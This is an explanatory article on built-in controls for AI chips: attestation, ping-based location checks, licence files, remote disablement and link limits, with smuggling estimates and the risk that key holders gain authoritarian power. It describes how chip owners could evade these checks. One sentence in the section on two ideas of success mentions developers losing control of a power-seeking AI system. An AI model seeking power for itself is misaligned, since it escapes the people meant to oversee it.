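# Controls built into AI chips: a way to enforce safety or a tool for authoritarian power

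## AI chips, built-in controls and two ideas of success

An AI chip is a processor built for training and running large AI models in data centres, such as Nvidia's H100. A built-in control is any feature of the chip, its basic software or its enclosure that reports or limits how the chip is used. Engineers could design a chip to prove which country it is in, run only with a valid licence, or stop working on command. Researchers usually call these features hardware-enabled mechanisms, and since 2024 they have proposed using them to enforce American export rules and, in the longer term, limits on dangerous AI.

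Supporters and opponents of built-in controls could both be right about the same chip. Supporters think the controls could stop a reckless AI project that no inspector would ever see. Opponents worry that whoever ran them would gain power over everyone else who needs computing resources.

### Why governance looks to chips

Building a large AI model takes data, algorithms and computing power ("compute"). Anyone can copy data, an algorithm or a finished model and send it abroad in minutes, and a government can do little to get it back. Compute comes from chips, which are physical objects. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Sastry, Heim and colleagues gave four reasons why compute matters to regulators: it is detectable, excludable and quantifiable, and very few firms supply it.

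Detectable means that large AI projects are hard to hide. Developers may train a leading model on more than 100,000 H100s, according to *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025). At 700 watts each, 100,000 chips draw 70 megawatts, excluding cooling. Excludable means that a seller can refuse to supply a chip. Quantifiable means that people can count chips and rate their speed. Epoch AI, a research institute, keeps a database of AI chip sales. Its total passed 15 million "H100 equivalents" (a unit that converts every chip into H100s) in January 2026, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. The count is approximate because the institute worked from financial reports and analysts' estimates, and it doesn't show where any particular chip ended up.

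The supply chain has a few very narrow points. Nvidia, an American company, designs most of the chips, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes them, and ASML in the Netherlands builds the most important machines that TSMC needs. Some current figures:

- Nvidia's chips provide over 60% of the world's AI computing capacity on Epoch AI's estimates, with Google's and Amazon's own designs making up much of the rest.
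- TSMC held 73% of the market for making chips that other firms design, for two quarters running up to mid-2026, according to Counterpoint Research.
- Its nearest competitors are far behind. In the last quarter of 2025 Samsung had 7.1% and China's SMIC 5.2%, in the table that Evertiq's *AI demand lifts top foundries' Q4 revenue, Samsung gains share* (2026) printed, against 70.4% for TSMC.

The TSMC figures cover chips for phones, cars and everything else, so they probably understate the company's position in AI chips.

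Some steps in making AI chips have one to three manufacturers, according to a summary of the Sastry report by the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, a Cambridge research centre. By comparison, each dual-use product on the control list of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a club of states that restricts exports of nuclear-related goods, has between 6 and 59. The centre also gives the report's estimate that data-centre AI chips were fewer than 1 in 400,000 of all chips made in 2022. A rule on AI chips could therefore leave almost all other electronics unaffected.

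Ownership of the chips is concentrated too. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71% of AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% at the start of 2024, according to a separate Epoch AI dataset. This means a regulator has fewer companies to deal with, but also that these firms already decide who else can use most of the world's AI hardware.

Controls on chips can't reach every dangerous AI system. In *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute*, Heim, Anderljung and Belfield (2024) pointed to AlphaFold 2, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins better than any person can. Its developers used about a hundredth of the compute that went into models like GPT-4, and any limit low enough to catch a program of that size would also catch a great deal of harmless work. Better algorithms also reduce the compute needed for a given ability.

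The more ambitious controls may also take too long to become useful. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) cites an estimate that chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop them, and that chips with those controls would need about four more years to become common enough to matter. Ansari thinks chip manufacturing may stay as concentrated as it is now for only about that long.

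### Keys, signatures, firmware and attestation

Built-in controls use methods from ordinary computer security. During production, the manufacturer puts a different secret key, which is a very large number, inside each chip. A protected part of the circuit stores the key and can calculate with it, but no other part can read it. Each secret key has a matching public key that the manufacturer can share with anyone.

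A digital signature is a string of numbers that a computer calculates from a message and a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the owner of the secret key signed the message and that nobody has altered it since. In practice, nobody without the secret key can produce a signature that passes this check. A signature copied onto a different message also fails.

Firmware is the low-level software that starts a device and runs its basic functions. Manufacturers can update it after the sale, which is why some proposals would add controls to chips that customers already own. To keep out tampered versions, a manufacturer signs its firmware and builds its public key into the chip. The chip checks the signature each time it starts and won't load firmware that fails the check.

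The iPhone is a familiar example of a built-in control. Apple signs the software it approves, and the phone will not install an application that lacks a valid signature. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, uses this case to show how ordinary the technology is. The case also shows that Apple controls the check because it holds the signing key, even though the customer owns the phone.

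Attestation works in the other direction: the chip does the signing and somebody outside does the checking. In outline:

1. The checker, who might be a regulator or a cloud customer, sends the chip a random number that nobody has used before.
2. The chip calculates a short fingerprint of the firmware it is running.
3. It signs the fingerprint and the random number together, with its own secret key.
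4. The checker verifies the signature with the public key and compares the fingerprint with a list of approved versions.

The signature identifies the chip and the fingerprint identifies the software. The random number prevents anyone from reusing an answer that the chip gave before someone changed its firmware. Google already uses a method of this kind to confirm that nobody has compromised the chips in its data centres, and some online games use a similar security component to catch cheats, as CNAS notes. Nvidia's AI training chips also have cryptographic modules, according to a Wired article quoted by CNAS (2024).

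Attestation proves that a known chip is running known software. Anything more it reveals, such as what the owner is computing, depends on what that software records and reports.

Two kinds of secret key are involved. One stays inside the chip, which uses it to sign statements that outsiders can trust. A company or agency holds the other and uses it to sign the instructions, updates or licences that the chip accepts. Whoever has the second kind is the key holder, and can permit or stop the chip's use.

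### Three controls and the weakness they share

Location verification checks that a chip is in a country or region where it is allowed, for instance by timing how fast it returns a signed reply to a server in a known place. A usage licence is a signed file that permits a specific chip to run for a set time or amount of computation. Remote disablement stops or slows a chip after its sale, by sending a command or withholding a permission the chip needs. The last two overlap, since a key holder can disable a chip by declining to renew its licence.

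All three depend on secrets and checks inside hardware that the owner keeps in its own building. An owner who wants to defeat a control can take the chip to a laboratory, open it, and spend months working on it. Most commercial security features aren't built to prevent this, because they exist to protect the owner against outsiders. CNAS accepts that manufacturers don't usually design them to withstand a well-funded attacker with physical access. Academic researchers have carried out successful physical attacks on commercial processors that offer attestation.

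How much this matters depends on who owns the chips. CNAS separates owners with little reason to cheat from those who would cheat in secret and those who would do it openly. For the first two groups, it may be enough to make chips "tamper-evident", so that an attempt to open one leaves marks an inspector can find later. Ansari argues for this standard in general and compares it with the approach of the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors look for signs that a state has diverted nuclear material but don't try to make diversion physically impossible. Tamper-evident chips only help where inspectors can get in. An openly hostile state would keep them out, so its chips would have to be tamper-proof, which is much harder to achieve. A half-secure control could therefore bind small companies while a government with good laboratories got around it.

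### Where the proposals came from

According to Sastry and colleagues, Tim Hwang was one of the first to write about chips as a lever on AI, in 2018. The present proposals owe more to export law. In October 2022 the US Commerce Department restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China. Officials had difficulty enforcing the restrictions from the start because they had no reliable way to find out who held a chip after it left the country. CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024) reports that one smuggler set up a shell company in Malaysia, ordered 2,400 AI chips from a reseller, put them in a local data centre to satisfy inspectors and then shipped them to China. It also reports that in October 2023 the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls, tightened the rules and asked the public for "hardware-based technical solutions" that would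 limit the training of large, dangerous models. Chips with such controls might be exempt from the restrictions.

Three reports followed within four months. CNAS published the first, *Secure, Governable Chips*, on 8 January 2024. It proposed a hardened security module on every high-end data-centre AI chip. The module would check that the firmware was genuine and up to date and, if the rules required a licence, that the chip had a current one from the manufacturer or a regulator. If either check failed, the chip would not run. CNAS thought leading firms could build this in 18 months to four years. It presented the idea partly as a way to ease the burden on American industry, since a government that could restrict particular users would have less need to ban sales to whole countries. It also insisted that the module required neither secret monitoring nor back doors.

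Ten days later RAND, another American research institute, published *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*, an 81-page working paper whose subtitle cites the export-control categories that BIS applies to AI chips. Its abstract, which Longterm Wiki reproduces in *RAND's research on Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*, emphasizes how attackers might compromise such mechanisms and how designers could protect them.

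The Sastry report, published on 14 February, covered much more than export control. Its 19 authors came from OpenAI, the Centre for the Governance of AI, several universities and other organisations. They described twelve ways to use compute in governance, including an international chip registry, remote enforcement through hardware, and a rule that several parties must agree before a risky training run can start. The authors disagreed considerably about which of the twelve would be desirable, and they listed the concentration of power and threats to privacy among the dangers.

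Engineers took up the subject later. Ansari, a computing researcher at the University of Chester, complains that policy researchers, lawyers and political scientists wrote nearly all of this literature without asking whether anyone could build the devices. He rated 20 mechanisms for readiness and found that the ones an international treaty would need most are the least mature.

The proposals are still shaped by their origin in export control. In the CNAS design, an American manufacturer or regulator would naturally hold the key, and foreign buyers would be the first to be subject to the controls. Someone who wants built-in controls for AI safety starts from a plan drawn up for a different purpose.

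### Two ideas of success

People can agree on how a control works and still disagree about whether to want it, because they are trying to avoid different things.

One idea of success is to prevent uncontrolled development, in which actors whom nobody can check or stop build dangerous AI. The actor might be a company that trains a model able to help with biological weapons and turns testers away, or a state with a secret military programme. O'Gara and colleagues add the possibility that developers lose control of an AI system that seeks power for itself. On this view, the worst situation is one where everyone can see the danger coming but no one can stop it.

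The other idea of success is to prevent durable control, meaning power held by a state, a firm or a small group that others can no longer remove or limit. A government that voters can dismiss or a company that rivals can undercut is powerful but does not have durable control. AI could help someone gain such control, for example through mass surveillance or through automation that leaves most people dependent on a few owners. O'Gara and colleagues mention both dangers. Chip controls could also help someone gain it. Heim and colleagues favour governing compute but warn that it can also "entrench authoritarian regimes". *The threat of on-chip AI hardware controls*, an essay that opposes the proposals, disputes the assumption that national security should come first.

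The same action often serves both aims. For example, stopping a group from building a very powerful AI unchecked would serve both, because the group might use the AI to put itself beyond anyone's control. The aims conflict when the means of stopping people also gives power to whoever controls it.

Suppose every AI chip needs a new licence each month, and one agency signs them all. A company starts to train a model that outside experts believe could help people make a pathogen, and refuses to let them test it. The agency doesn't sign next month's licences, and the company's 50,000 chips stop. The agency has prevented a case of uncontrolled development without anyone having to raid the data centre. A few years later a new government takes over the agency. It uses the same method to stop the chips of a newspaper group that has been investigating ministers, then those of a university, then those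 of a neighbouring country that has turned down a trade deal. In every case the chip checks only that the signature is valid and the date is current, so it stops whatever the agency's reasons are. If nearly all the world's AI chips need this agency's signature, the people it cuts off have almost nowhere else to get chips, including anyone who might have used computing power to organise against the government.

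As one remedy, Heim and colleagues suggested dividing control of such a switch among several parties, who would vote on the riskiest uses. Some nuclear weapons already have locks that need more than one authorised person to open them.

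## Checking where a chip is

Location verification gives its operator less power than a licence or an off switch, because it only reports where a chip is and doesn't stop it from running. It is also the control closest to everyday use. Supporters want it mainly to curb smuggling, which BIS has struggled to detect since the export restrictions began.

### How many chips smugglers move

Most AI chips are shipped from factories abroad, so American officials get few chances to stop them. A chip may then pass through a server maker, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches its user, and any of them could divert it. Jacob Feldgoise of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University explained this in *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026), an interview about the study of location verification he wrote with two colleagues.

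Officials do catch some smugglers. On 1 October 2026 US authorities arrested a man they accuse of sending servers worth more than $300 million to China with paperwork listing Malaysia and Singapore as the destinations, according to El Español's *A la caza del chip de IA* (2026). They have also hidden trackers in shipments, as Fortune's *U.S. secretly tracked AI shipments* (2025) reported, but only in those already under investigation.

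Officials don't catch every smuggled chip, so researchers use known cases to build statistical models that estimate the total. CNAS (2025) gives a central estimate of about 140,000 chips smuggled into China in 2024. According to Kellerman's *This Chip will Self-Destruct*, that many chips would equal 6% of China's capacity for running AI models and 10% of its capacity for training them, and the higher estimates would raise those shares to 30% and 40%.

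Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) covers all smuggling up to the end of 2025 and counts in H100 equivalents, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. The institute is 90% confident that smugglers moved between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100 equivalents. Its median estimate is 660,000, about a third of China's total compute. Indictments and press investigations account for nearly 300,000 diverted or missing units. That is about the bottom of the range, so the low estimate would be right only if almost no smuggling had gone unnoticed, or if some of the missing chips never reached China.

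C4ADS (2026) searched for documents instead of estimating a total. C4ADS is an American nonprofit funded mostly by the US government, according to Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold*. In Chinese government records from July 2025 to January 2026, it found universities and research institutes buying at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips for $1.7 million as part of much larger contracts. In trade data for 2023 to 2025, it found 50 shipments, worth about $13.4 million, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China. It also examined Megaspeed, a Singapore company that imported $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware from 2022 to 2025 and whose ultimate owners may have ties to China. The $4.6 billion is the total value of those imports, not an estimate of smuggling.

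C4ADS documented about $15 million in purchases and shipments, which is tiny compared with Epoch AI's estimate. It counted only chips that the records mention explicitly and thinks its findings almost certainly understate the true volume, so the study is better evidence of how chips travel than of how many do.

Nvidia calls smuggling a "nonfactor". Its spokesperson said the diversion in recent court cases was less than half a percent, according to The Vanguard USA's *Exposed GPU monitors reveal Nvidia B300s on China IPs* (2026). But court cases include only the smuggling that prosecutors have found, and the dispute is about the smuggling they haven't found.

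### Timing a signed reply

Ping-based location verification relies on the fact that no signal travels faster than light. It adds a clock to the attestation procedure:

1. An operator, such as the manufacturer or a regulator, sets up a trusted server in a place that it knows. Engineers call this server a landmark.
2. The server sends the chip a fresh random number and starts its clock.
3. The chip signs the number and returns it.
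4. The server stops its clock, checks the signature, and works out the greatest distance that the signal could have covered.

The number also has to be unpredictable. If the owner could guess it, the chip could answer before the number arrived and appear closer than it is. The server measures the time, so the owner gains nothing by tampering with the chip's clock.

If *t* is the round-trip time and *s* the speed of the signal, the distance *D* between chip and server obeys

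D ≤ s × t / 2

The division by two accounts for the signal travelling out and back. Light in a fibre-optic cable covers about 200,000 km per second, two-thirds of its speed in a vacuum. That is 200 km per millisecond, so each millisecond of round-trip time allows for up to 100 km of distance.

Suppose a company in Kuala Lumpur buys an H100, and the nearest landmark is in Singapore, about 300 km away. Along a straight cable, the reply would take 3 milliseconds. Real cables bend and network equipment adds delay, so the fastest reply might take 9 milliseconds. That would mean the chip is at most 900 km from Singapore.

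Apart from a few Chinese outposts on small islands and reefs, the part of China nearest to Singapore is the south coast of Hainan, about 1,970 km away. A signal in fibre needs at least 19.7 milliseconds to get there and back, so a valid reply in less time shows that the chip is not in Hainan or on the mainland, which is further away.

The operator has not shown that the chip is in Malaysia, because the area within 900 km of Singapore also includes most of Sumatra and part of southern Thailand. One landmark also can't serve the whole country. Kota Kinabalu, in the Malaysian part of Borneo, is about 1,450 km from Singapore, so a reply from a chip there takes at least 14.5 milliseconds and could easily take more than 19.7 on an indirect route. Checking that chip would require a closer landmark.

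An owner can delay a reply or send it by a longer route, but this can't make a distant chip look near, so it doesn't help to hide a chip in China. Delays can only add to the measured time, so the calculated limit is the true distance plus 100 km for every extra millisecond. If a smuggler in Hainan adds 10 milliseconds, the limit rises from 1,970 km to 2,970 km, and the larger circle still contains Hainan. Added delay can, however, stop the operator from clearing a chip.

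Ordinary delay has the same effect, including for honest owners. Even the time a chip spends calculating its signature counts as distance. Another paper titled *Location Verification for AI Chips*, whose writers interviewed seven professors, gives a more detailed plan. Each landmark would time about 20 replies and keep only the shortest time, which includes the least delay and so gives the tightest limit on the chip's distance.

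*Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), uses real timings between data centres to calculate how far a chip could be from a landmark server. With a landmark in Osaka, a chip in Tokyo would have a round-trip time of 9.33 milliseconds, which puts it within 933 km. That makes China implausible, though North Korea remains a theoretical possibility. A chip in Shanghai would have a round-trip time of 48.48 milliseconds, which gives a limit of 4,848 km, although Shanghai is only about 1,360 km from Osaka. The operator could neither rule out nor prove that this chip was in China. Internet traffic can take very indirect routes. In IAPS's data, a round trip between Seoul and Shanghai takes about 356 milliseconds, slightly longer than one between Seoul and Bratislava, which is around nine times as far away.

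The method has already worked in a test on H100s, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, a news report from September 2025. Dorsey (2026), in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, a commentary for the Heritage Foundation, also cites a demonstration on H100s in arguing that the method is promising. Nvidia has privately demonstrated software that estimates a chip's location from the delay in its communication with Nvidia's servers, according to TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling*. These demonstrations are good evidence that location checks can work on existing hardware, but weaker evidence that they would work against smugglers, who have physical access to the chip and want the check to fail.

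Cost is not a serious obstacle. If the only aim is to show that chips are not in restricted countries, IAPS thinks several dozen landmark servers at most would cover the world. It estimates that each server would cost roughly $1,500 to $3,000 to set up and $2,000 to $6,500 a year to run, so fifty would cost at most $475,000 in the first year. Nvidia and AMD chips would probably need only a firmware update.

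### How an owner could cheat

The speed of light gives only a crude limit on how far away a chip is, but an operator can locate the chip better by combining several landmarks. Under the more detailed plan, the landmarks would first ping one another over known distances to learn how long signals usually take in each region. Each would then use the chip's response time to estimate a more realistic distance, and the operator would look for the area where the distances agree. Researchers have located machines to within 100 km in Europe with 80 landmarks, and about as precisely in the United States with 450.

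The better location estimate depends on assumptions about normal traffic, which an owner can break. Delaying replies to some landmarks but not others moves the estimated position. IAPS cites an experiment in which researchers shifted it by up to 1,000 km with a 74% chance of escaping detection. An owner could also lease "dark fibre", a private strand of cable without the usual congestion, and reply faster than the operator expects. IAPS estimates that a line between Kaliningrad in Russia and Gdansk in Poland would cost $7,800 to $117,000 a month, which many companies could afford.

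Neither trick defeats the strict limit. A chip in Hainan with a perfect private cable to Singapore still needs 19.7 milliseconds for the round trip. A radio or laser link could be faster, since its signals travel at almost the full speed of light. A cautious operator could allow for this by counting 150 km per millisecond instead of 100, which lowers the threshold for Hainan to about 13 milliseconds. The Kuala Lumpur chip in the example would still pass, but IAPS thinks the stricter rule might fail to clear honest owners more than half the time overall.

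A stolen key is a worse problem, because an owner could open the chip, copy its secret key to a cheap computer in Kuala Lumpur and move the chip to Shenzhen, while the computer answers every challenge correctly and on time. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel propose identifying a chip by small physical peculiarities of its hardware instead of a stored key. They re-identified chips with up to 100% accuracy, though only in small-scale tests.

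How much these attacks matter depends on the scale. IAPS expects capable and determined owners to get around the check, and compares it to a spam filter, which people keep using even though some spam gets through. A central registry listing each chip's buyer and expected location would make cheating harder, because a smuggler who relied on false delays would need chips registered close to where they really were. Feldgoise expects location checks to produce leads for investigators and raise the cost of smuggling, but says nobody can know exactly how much smuggling that added cost would deter.

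### Other ways to find a chip

The alternatives have their own weaknesses:

- Satellite positioning such as GPS can be accurate to about 3 metres, but the signal is easy to forge. Researchers built a working attack for around $200, and others steered a yacht off course without its instruments showing anything wrong. GPS reception inside a data centre is also poor. Authenticated signals from Galileo, the European system, would be harder to fake, but the owner would have to install antennas.
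- A chip's internet address gives a rough location, which a proxy server can disguise. In October 2026 the security firm Lava found 32 of Nvidia's B300 chips at addresses in China. It warned that the hardware could be elsewhere.
- A company can keep an inventory and declare where its chips are. This is cheap, and it works if the company is honest.
- Video inspections cost less than visits, but Avellar (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, warns that an owner could stage them or use AI to make fake footage.
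- On-site inspections are effective but take a lot of labour, so Avellar would keep them for high-risk exports. Smugglers can still fool inspectors. The shell company in Malaysia did so with its 2,400 chips, and BISI's *AI Chip Smuggling*, from a British research institute, describes audits that smugglers passed with replica servers that didn't work.

In the CSET study, Feldgoise and his colleagues asked whether each kind of check is verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspections and pings met all four criteria. They then compared costs in more than 10 million simulated scenarios, and inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than pings. This result depends on the simulation's assumptions, but it is fairly strong because it held across so many combinations of them. The researchers still see serious limitations in pings and want inspections as a supplement,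 especially to follow up suspicious results. Avellar also favours using pings first.

An owner may object to any contact with outside servers. Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* describes a less intrusive design in which neighbouring machines regularly confirm one another's presence. The operator learns only that the machines are still together, not where they are. To avoid detection, a smuggler would have to move the whole group at once, which might not be hard for someone diverting an entire data centre.

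### What the check misses

Chips can't reply to pings until someone installs them. Avellar points out that pings therefore show little during shipping and warehousing, which is when smugglers usually have their chance. Crawford (2026), in *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?*, cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 of Nvidia's H200 chips were in storage in Hong Kong, waiting to go to mainland China. Some or all of those exports may have been lawful, but pings could not have located the chips.

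When a chip doesn't respond to a location check, the cause is often innocent. Ordinary firewalls block the messages that the check needs, so each owner has to change its network settings. Machines break down, and owners switch them off to save money. Some secure data centres have no internet connection, and for these the Center for AI Safety, an advocacy group that supports pings, suggests periodic on-site audits. If one chip in a hundred were silent on a given day for such reasons, an operator that treated every silent chip as suspicious would get 10,000 alarms a day from a registry of a million exported chips, almost all of them false.

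The more detailed plan would reduce false alarms by comparing readings over hours or days, flagging only persistent patterns, and requiring owners to report when they sell a chip or take it out of service, but these measures would give a smuggler a few days' start. A failed check could also trigger a lock on the chip, a form of remote disablement. Because chips can fail to respond for many innocent reasons, an automatic lock would stop a lot of honest work.

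The check also can't detect remote use. A Chinese company that US rules bar from buying an H100 may be able to rent time on one in Malaysia, and the chip would pass every ping because it is where it should be. ChinaTalk's *BIS (Finally) Takes a Stand* estimates that rented cloud computing supplies two-fifths of China's AI compute. If so, renting could matter as much as smuggling, although ChinaTalk's share and Epoch AI's may rest on different totals and shouldn't be added together. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* similarly argues that location alone doesn't show whether a chip in a Singapore server is serving an American company's regional customers or belongs to a cluster controlled by an intermediary with ties to China.

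Location pings can help keep chips away from a country that a government already distrusts, but they give no warning of a reckless AI project in a permitted country, whether the company owns its chips or rents them.

### What an honest owner gives away

O'Gara and colleagues argue that accurate location reports could reduce the burden of export rules on honest owners, because those owners could prove that they had not passed their chips on.

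From each check, the operator learns which chip replied, when, from what network address, and within what distance of each landmark. The exchange doesn't show what the chip is computing. But several months of records could show when a company adds, moves or switches off chips, and a registry would link those records to the company's name. IAPS lists detecting large clusters, which might be training AI models, among the possible uses. A rival or a foreign intelligence service would also want this information.

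IAPS says the method would not allow invasive monitoring, because owners would be making claims about their own chips. That is fair if the scheme is voluntary. But an owner who refused would become a suspect if the law required the claims, or lose its supplier if a manufacturer made them a condition of sale.

Who receives the data depends on who runs the landmarks, and IAPS leaves open whether that should be manufacturers or an agency such as BIS. Under the Chip Security Act, a bill that a House committee approved in March 2026, companies would do the checking. But a company may collect much more than location. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence, which it now requires AI cloud firms outside the United States to use, also gathers power consumption, temperature and system configuration, according to CafeF's *Không gắn thiết bị GPS như AirTag*. Power consumption alone is a good indication of how heavily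 a customer is using its chips. Such data can also leak. Lava made its discovery through a different Nvidia monitoring tool that organisations had left open to the internet, which exposed the models and unique identifiers of more than 12,000 chips belonging to nearly 300 organisations.

An operator that only wanted to enforce export rules could record only whether each chip was cleared and delete the timings, but nothing in the chip would force it to. The operator could also add landmark servers later and locate the same chips far more precisely without changing the hardware, as long as the chips' owners let the new servers through their firewalls.

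## Licences that a chip needs in order to run

A location check can show that a chip has gone missing, but the chip will still work for whoever has it. A usage licence is meant to prevent this. The chip does a limited amount of work and then needs a new signed file, which a smuggler would have to get from the key holder. Researchers usually call this "offline licensing", and CNAS compares it to the product keys that unlock commercial software.

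### One licence, from application to expiry

The most detailed public design comes from Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design*. Suppose a company in Kuala Lumpur owns 100 H100s and a regulator holds the key:

1. The company sends the regulator the identity number of each chip, by email or through a web portal. The regulator may also ask where the chips are and what they are for.
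2. If the regulator approves, it writes a small file for each chip. The file contains the chip's identity number, a serial number for the licence, and an allowance, for example 10¹⁵ (a million billion) clock cycles. The regulator signs the file with its secret key.
3. The company loads each file onto its chip.
4. The chip checks the signature with the regulator's public key, which is part of its firmware. It also checks that the identity number is its own and that the serial number is higher than any it has used before.
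5. If the file passes, the chip permanently records the serial number, so the company can't use the file twice, and adds the allowance to a meter.
6. The meter counts down while the chip works. At zero the chip looks for another stored licence. If there isn't one, it stops and displays a request for more.

The licence file lets a chip run for a set number of clock cycles, or ticks of its internal clock, rather than until an expiry date. At an assumed 1.7 billion cycles per second, a chip would use up 10¹⁵ cycles in 6.8 days of running. An expiry date would require a clock that the owner couldn't turn back, and designers would have to protect that too.

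If licences carry no date, however, an owner can hoard them. A company that had saved six could run its chips for almost six weeks after the regulator stopped signing new ones. Petrie proposes that the regulator issue more licences only after attestation that the chip has used its earlier ones.

A chip without a licence can slow down instead of stopping completely. In RAND's version, as Ansari describes it, performance falls to about 1% of normal. A cluster of 10,000 chips would then do the work of 100, which rules out a large training run. For an owner who serves customers, this would be almost as bad as a full stop, because an answer that used to take one second would take 100. O'Gara and colleagues mention a narrower option of slowing only one function, such as the transfer of data between the chip and its memory.

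None of this requires an internet connection. The chip already has the public key, so it needs only the licence file, which someone can bring in on a memory stick. Nvidia already supports something similar for its licensed software, letting customers with disconnected machines download licences from a portal and upload them by hand. Usage licences could therefore work in the isolated data centres that pings can't reach.

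Some chips may have no safe place to record which licences they have used. Petrie suggests that such a chip could generate a random number each time it starts, and the key holder could sign an authorisation for that number alone. People could still carry the number and the authorisation by hand, but they would have to do so after every restart.

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) recommended licences that last for days, so that a network failure doesn't stop honest owners' chips. But a chip with a longer licence also keeps running for longer after the key holder decides to stop it.

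### The firmware design of 2024

Petrie wanted something that companies could deploy quickly. A firmware update could add the licence check to chips that customers already owned, provided that the chips had three security features:

- Firmware verification, which prevents the owner from loading firmware that lacks the check.
- Rollback protection, a counter that only goes up and stops the chip from returning to a genuine but older version, written before licences existed.
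- Secure memory that keeps its contents without power and that the owner can't rewrite. It stores the chip's identity number and the record of used licences.

Nvidia's product brief for one version of the H100 mentions the first two. Petrie inferred the third, because a rollback counter needs this kind of memory. He estimated that engineers could build a proof of concept in three months and a sturdier version in six, and that deployment was possible within a year. He thought this was probably simpler than building the limits on cryptocurrency mining that Nvidia introduced in 2021, since a licence check doesn't need to detect what a chip is computing.

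It is unclear how much of the secure memory is free. It may have only tens or hundreds of unused bits. If each licence permanently uses up one bit, 100 spare bits would allow less than two years of 6.8-day licences. Monthly licences would last about eight years, but a chip could then keep running for up to a month after the regulator decided to stop it.

The weakness Petrie states most plainly is physical attack, which threatens every built-in control. He expected attackers to need expensive equipment and to struggle to repeat the attack reliably on thousands of chips, which is a fairer assumption about smugglers than about governments. Firmware mistakes could be cheaper to exploit. If the manufacturer signs a flawed version, attackers can exploit the flaw indefinitely on any chip that hasn't moved to a later version.

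Somebody also has to install the update. For chips already sold, Petrie suggested requiring it by law, or making it a condition of future purchases or of the warranty. A company running smuggled chips would probably ignore these requirements, so the design would do little about chips already in China.

Engineers don't seem to have got much further since. In April 2026 Ansari still rated metering inside the chip as needing research, which on his scale means plausible but without a working prototype. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026), published in July, draws a similar assessment of enforcement from recent surveys, so it isn't independent confirmation. Petrie's own 2025 paper moved the check out of the firmware and into thousands of small circuits in the silicon, because a determined attacker might defeat the firmware version at a single weak point. That design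 also exists only on paper. His one-year estimate remains untested, and the delay may be due more to manufacturers' unwillingness than to the difficulty of the engineering.

### What a monthly allowance permits

Take a cluster of 10,000 H100s. Assume that each can perform 10¹⁵ operations per second in the 16-bit number format that developers often use for training, and that useful work reaches 40% of that speed because chips spend time waiting for data. A 30-day month has 2,592,000 seconds, so the cluster can perform

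10,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 2,592,000 ≈ 1.04 × 10²⁵ operations

That is just above the 10²⁵ operations at which the European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk. The American reporting threshold in Executive Order 14110, which President Trump revoked in 2025, was ten times higher, and the cluster would need more than nine months to reach it.

Each chip would need 4.4 × 10¹⁵ clock cycles for the month. A regulator that wanted to review any training run before it passed 10²⁵ operations could license only 25 days' worth of cycles, enough for about 8.6 × 10²⁴. It could then refuse to sign another licence until the company explained what it was training.

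But clock cycles measure running time, and the amount of computation a chip does in that time varies. If the company's engineers reached 60% of full speed, they would pass 10²⁵ operations after 19 days, with almost a week of allowance left. To be certain of preventing this, the regulator would have to assume full speed and allow only 11.5 days. Newer chips also do more computation per cycle, so each chip model would need its own allowance.

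*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes that a national regulator or treaty body set budgets measured directly in operations. H100s already have counters for operations. Ansari considers these counters the weakest option against a hostile owner, because they were designed for debugging and are accessible through firmware. O'Gara and colleagues list other things a chip could meter, including energy and data transfers. Using several meters at once would make cheating harder, because an owner would have to falsify all of them consistently.

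A better meter still couldn't identify a training run. The chips would stop even if the company had spent its 25 days answering customers' questions. The company could also train a model for 25 days, save it unfinished, and continue on 10,000 chips that a sister company had licensed separately. An allowance limits a training run only if the key holder adds up the licences of all the chips that could be working together, which requires knowing who really controls them.

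### Limiting how many chips can work together

RAND also proposed a limit on linking chips, called "Fixed Set", that would make it harder to spread a training run across many chips. During training, thousands of chips each work out part of a correction to the model and constantly share their results. Answering a user takes far less traffic, because only the question and the reply go in and out.

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, give the example of 128 chips with fast links to one another and a very slow connection to everything else. That connection would be fast enough for text but too slow for the corrections that training requires. On the assumptions used above, 128 H100s would take more than six years to perform 10²⁵ operations, so this limit would stop a single large run much more effectively than a monthly allowance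 would.

The limit also gives less power to whoever sets it. If the manufacturer fixed it at the factory, the owner would never have to ask for a renewal. But nobody could lift it for a developer with a good reason to train a large model, unless the design included a key for that purpose.

Scher and Thiergart think the limit would require only minor changes to existing technology, though someone would need physical access to the data centres to monitor it. They are less confident that the limit would last, because developers are getting better at training over slow connections. Groups of perhaps 5,000 chips each might eventually carry out a large training run together, and inspectors might then have to watch even fairly small data centres.

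### Intel's pay-to-unlock processors

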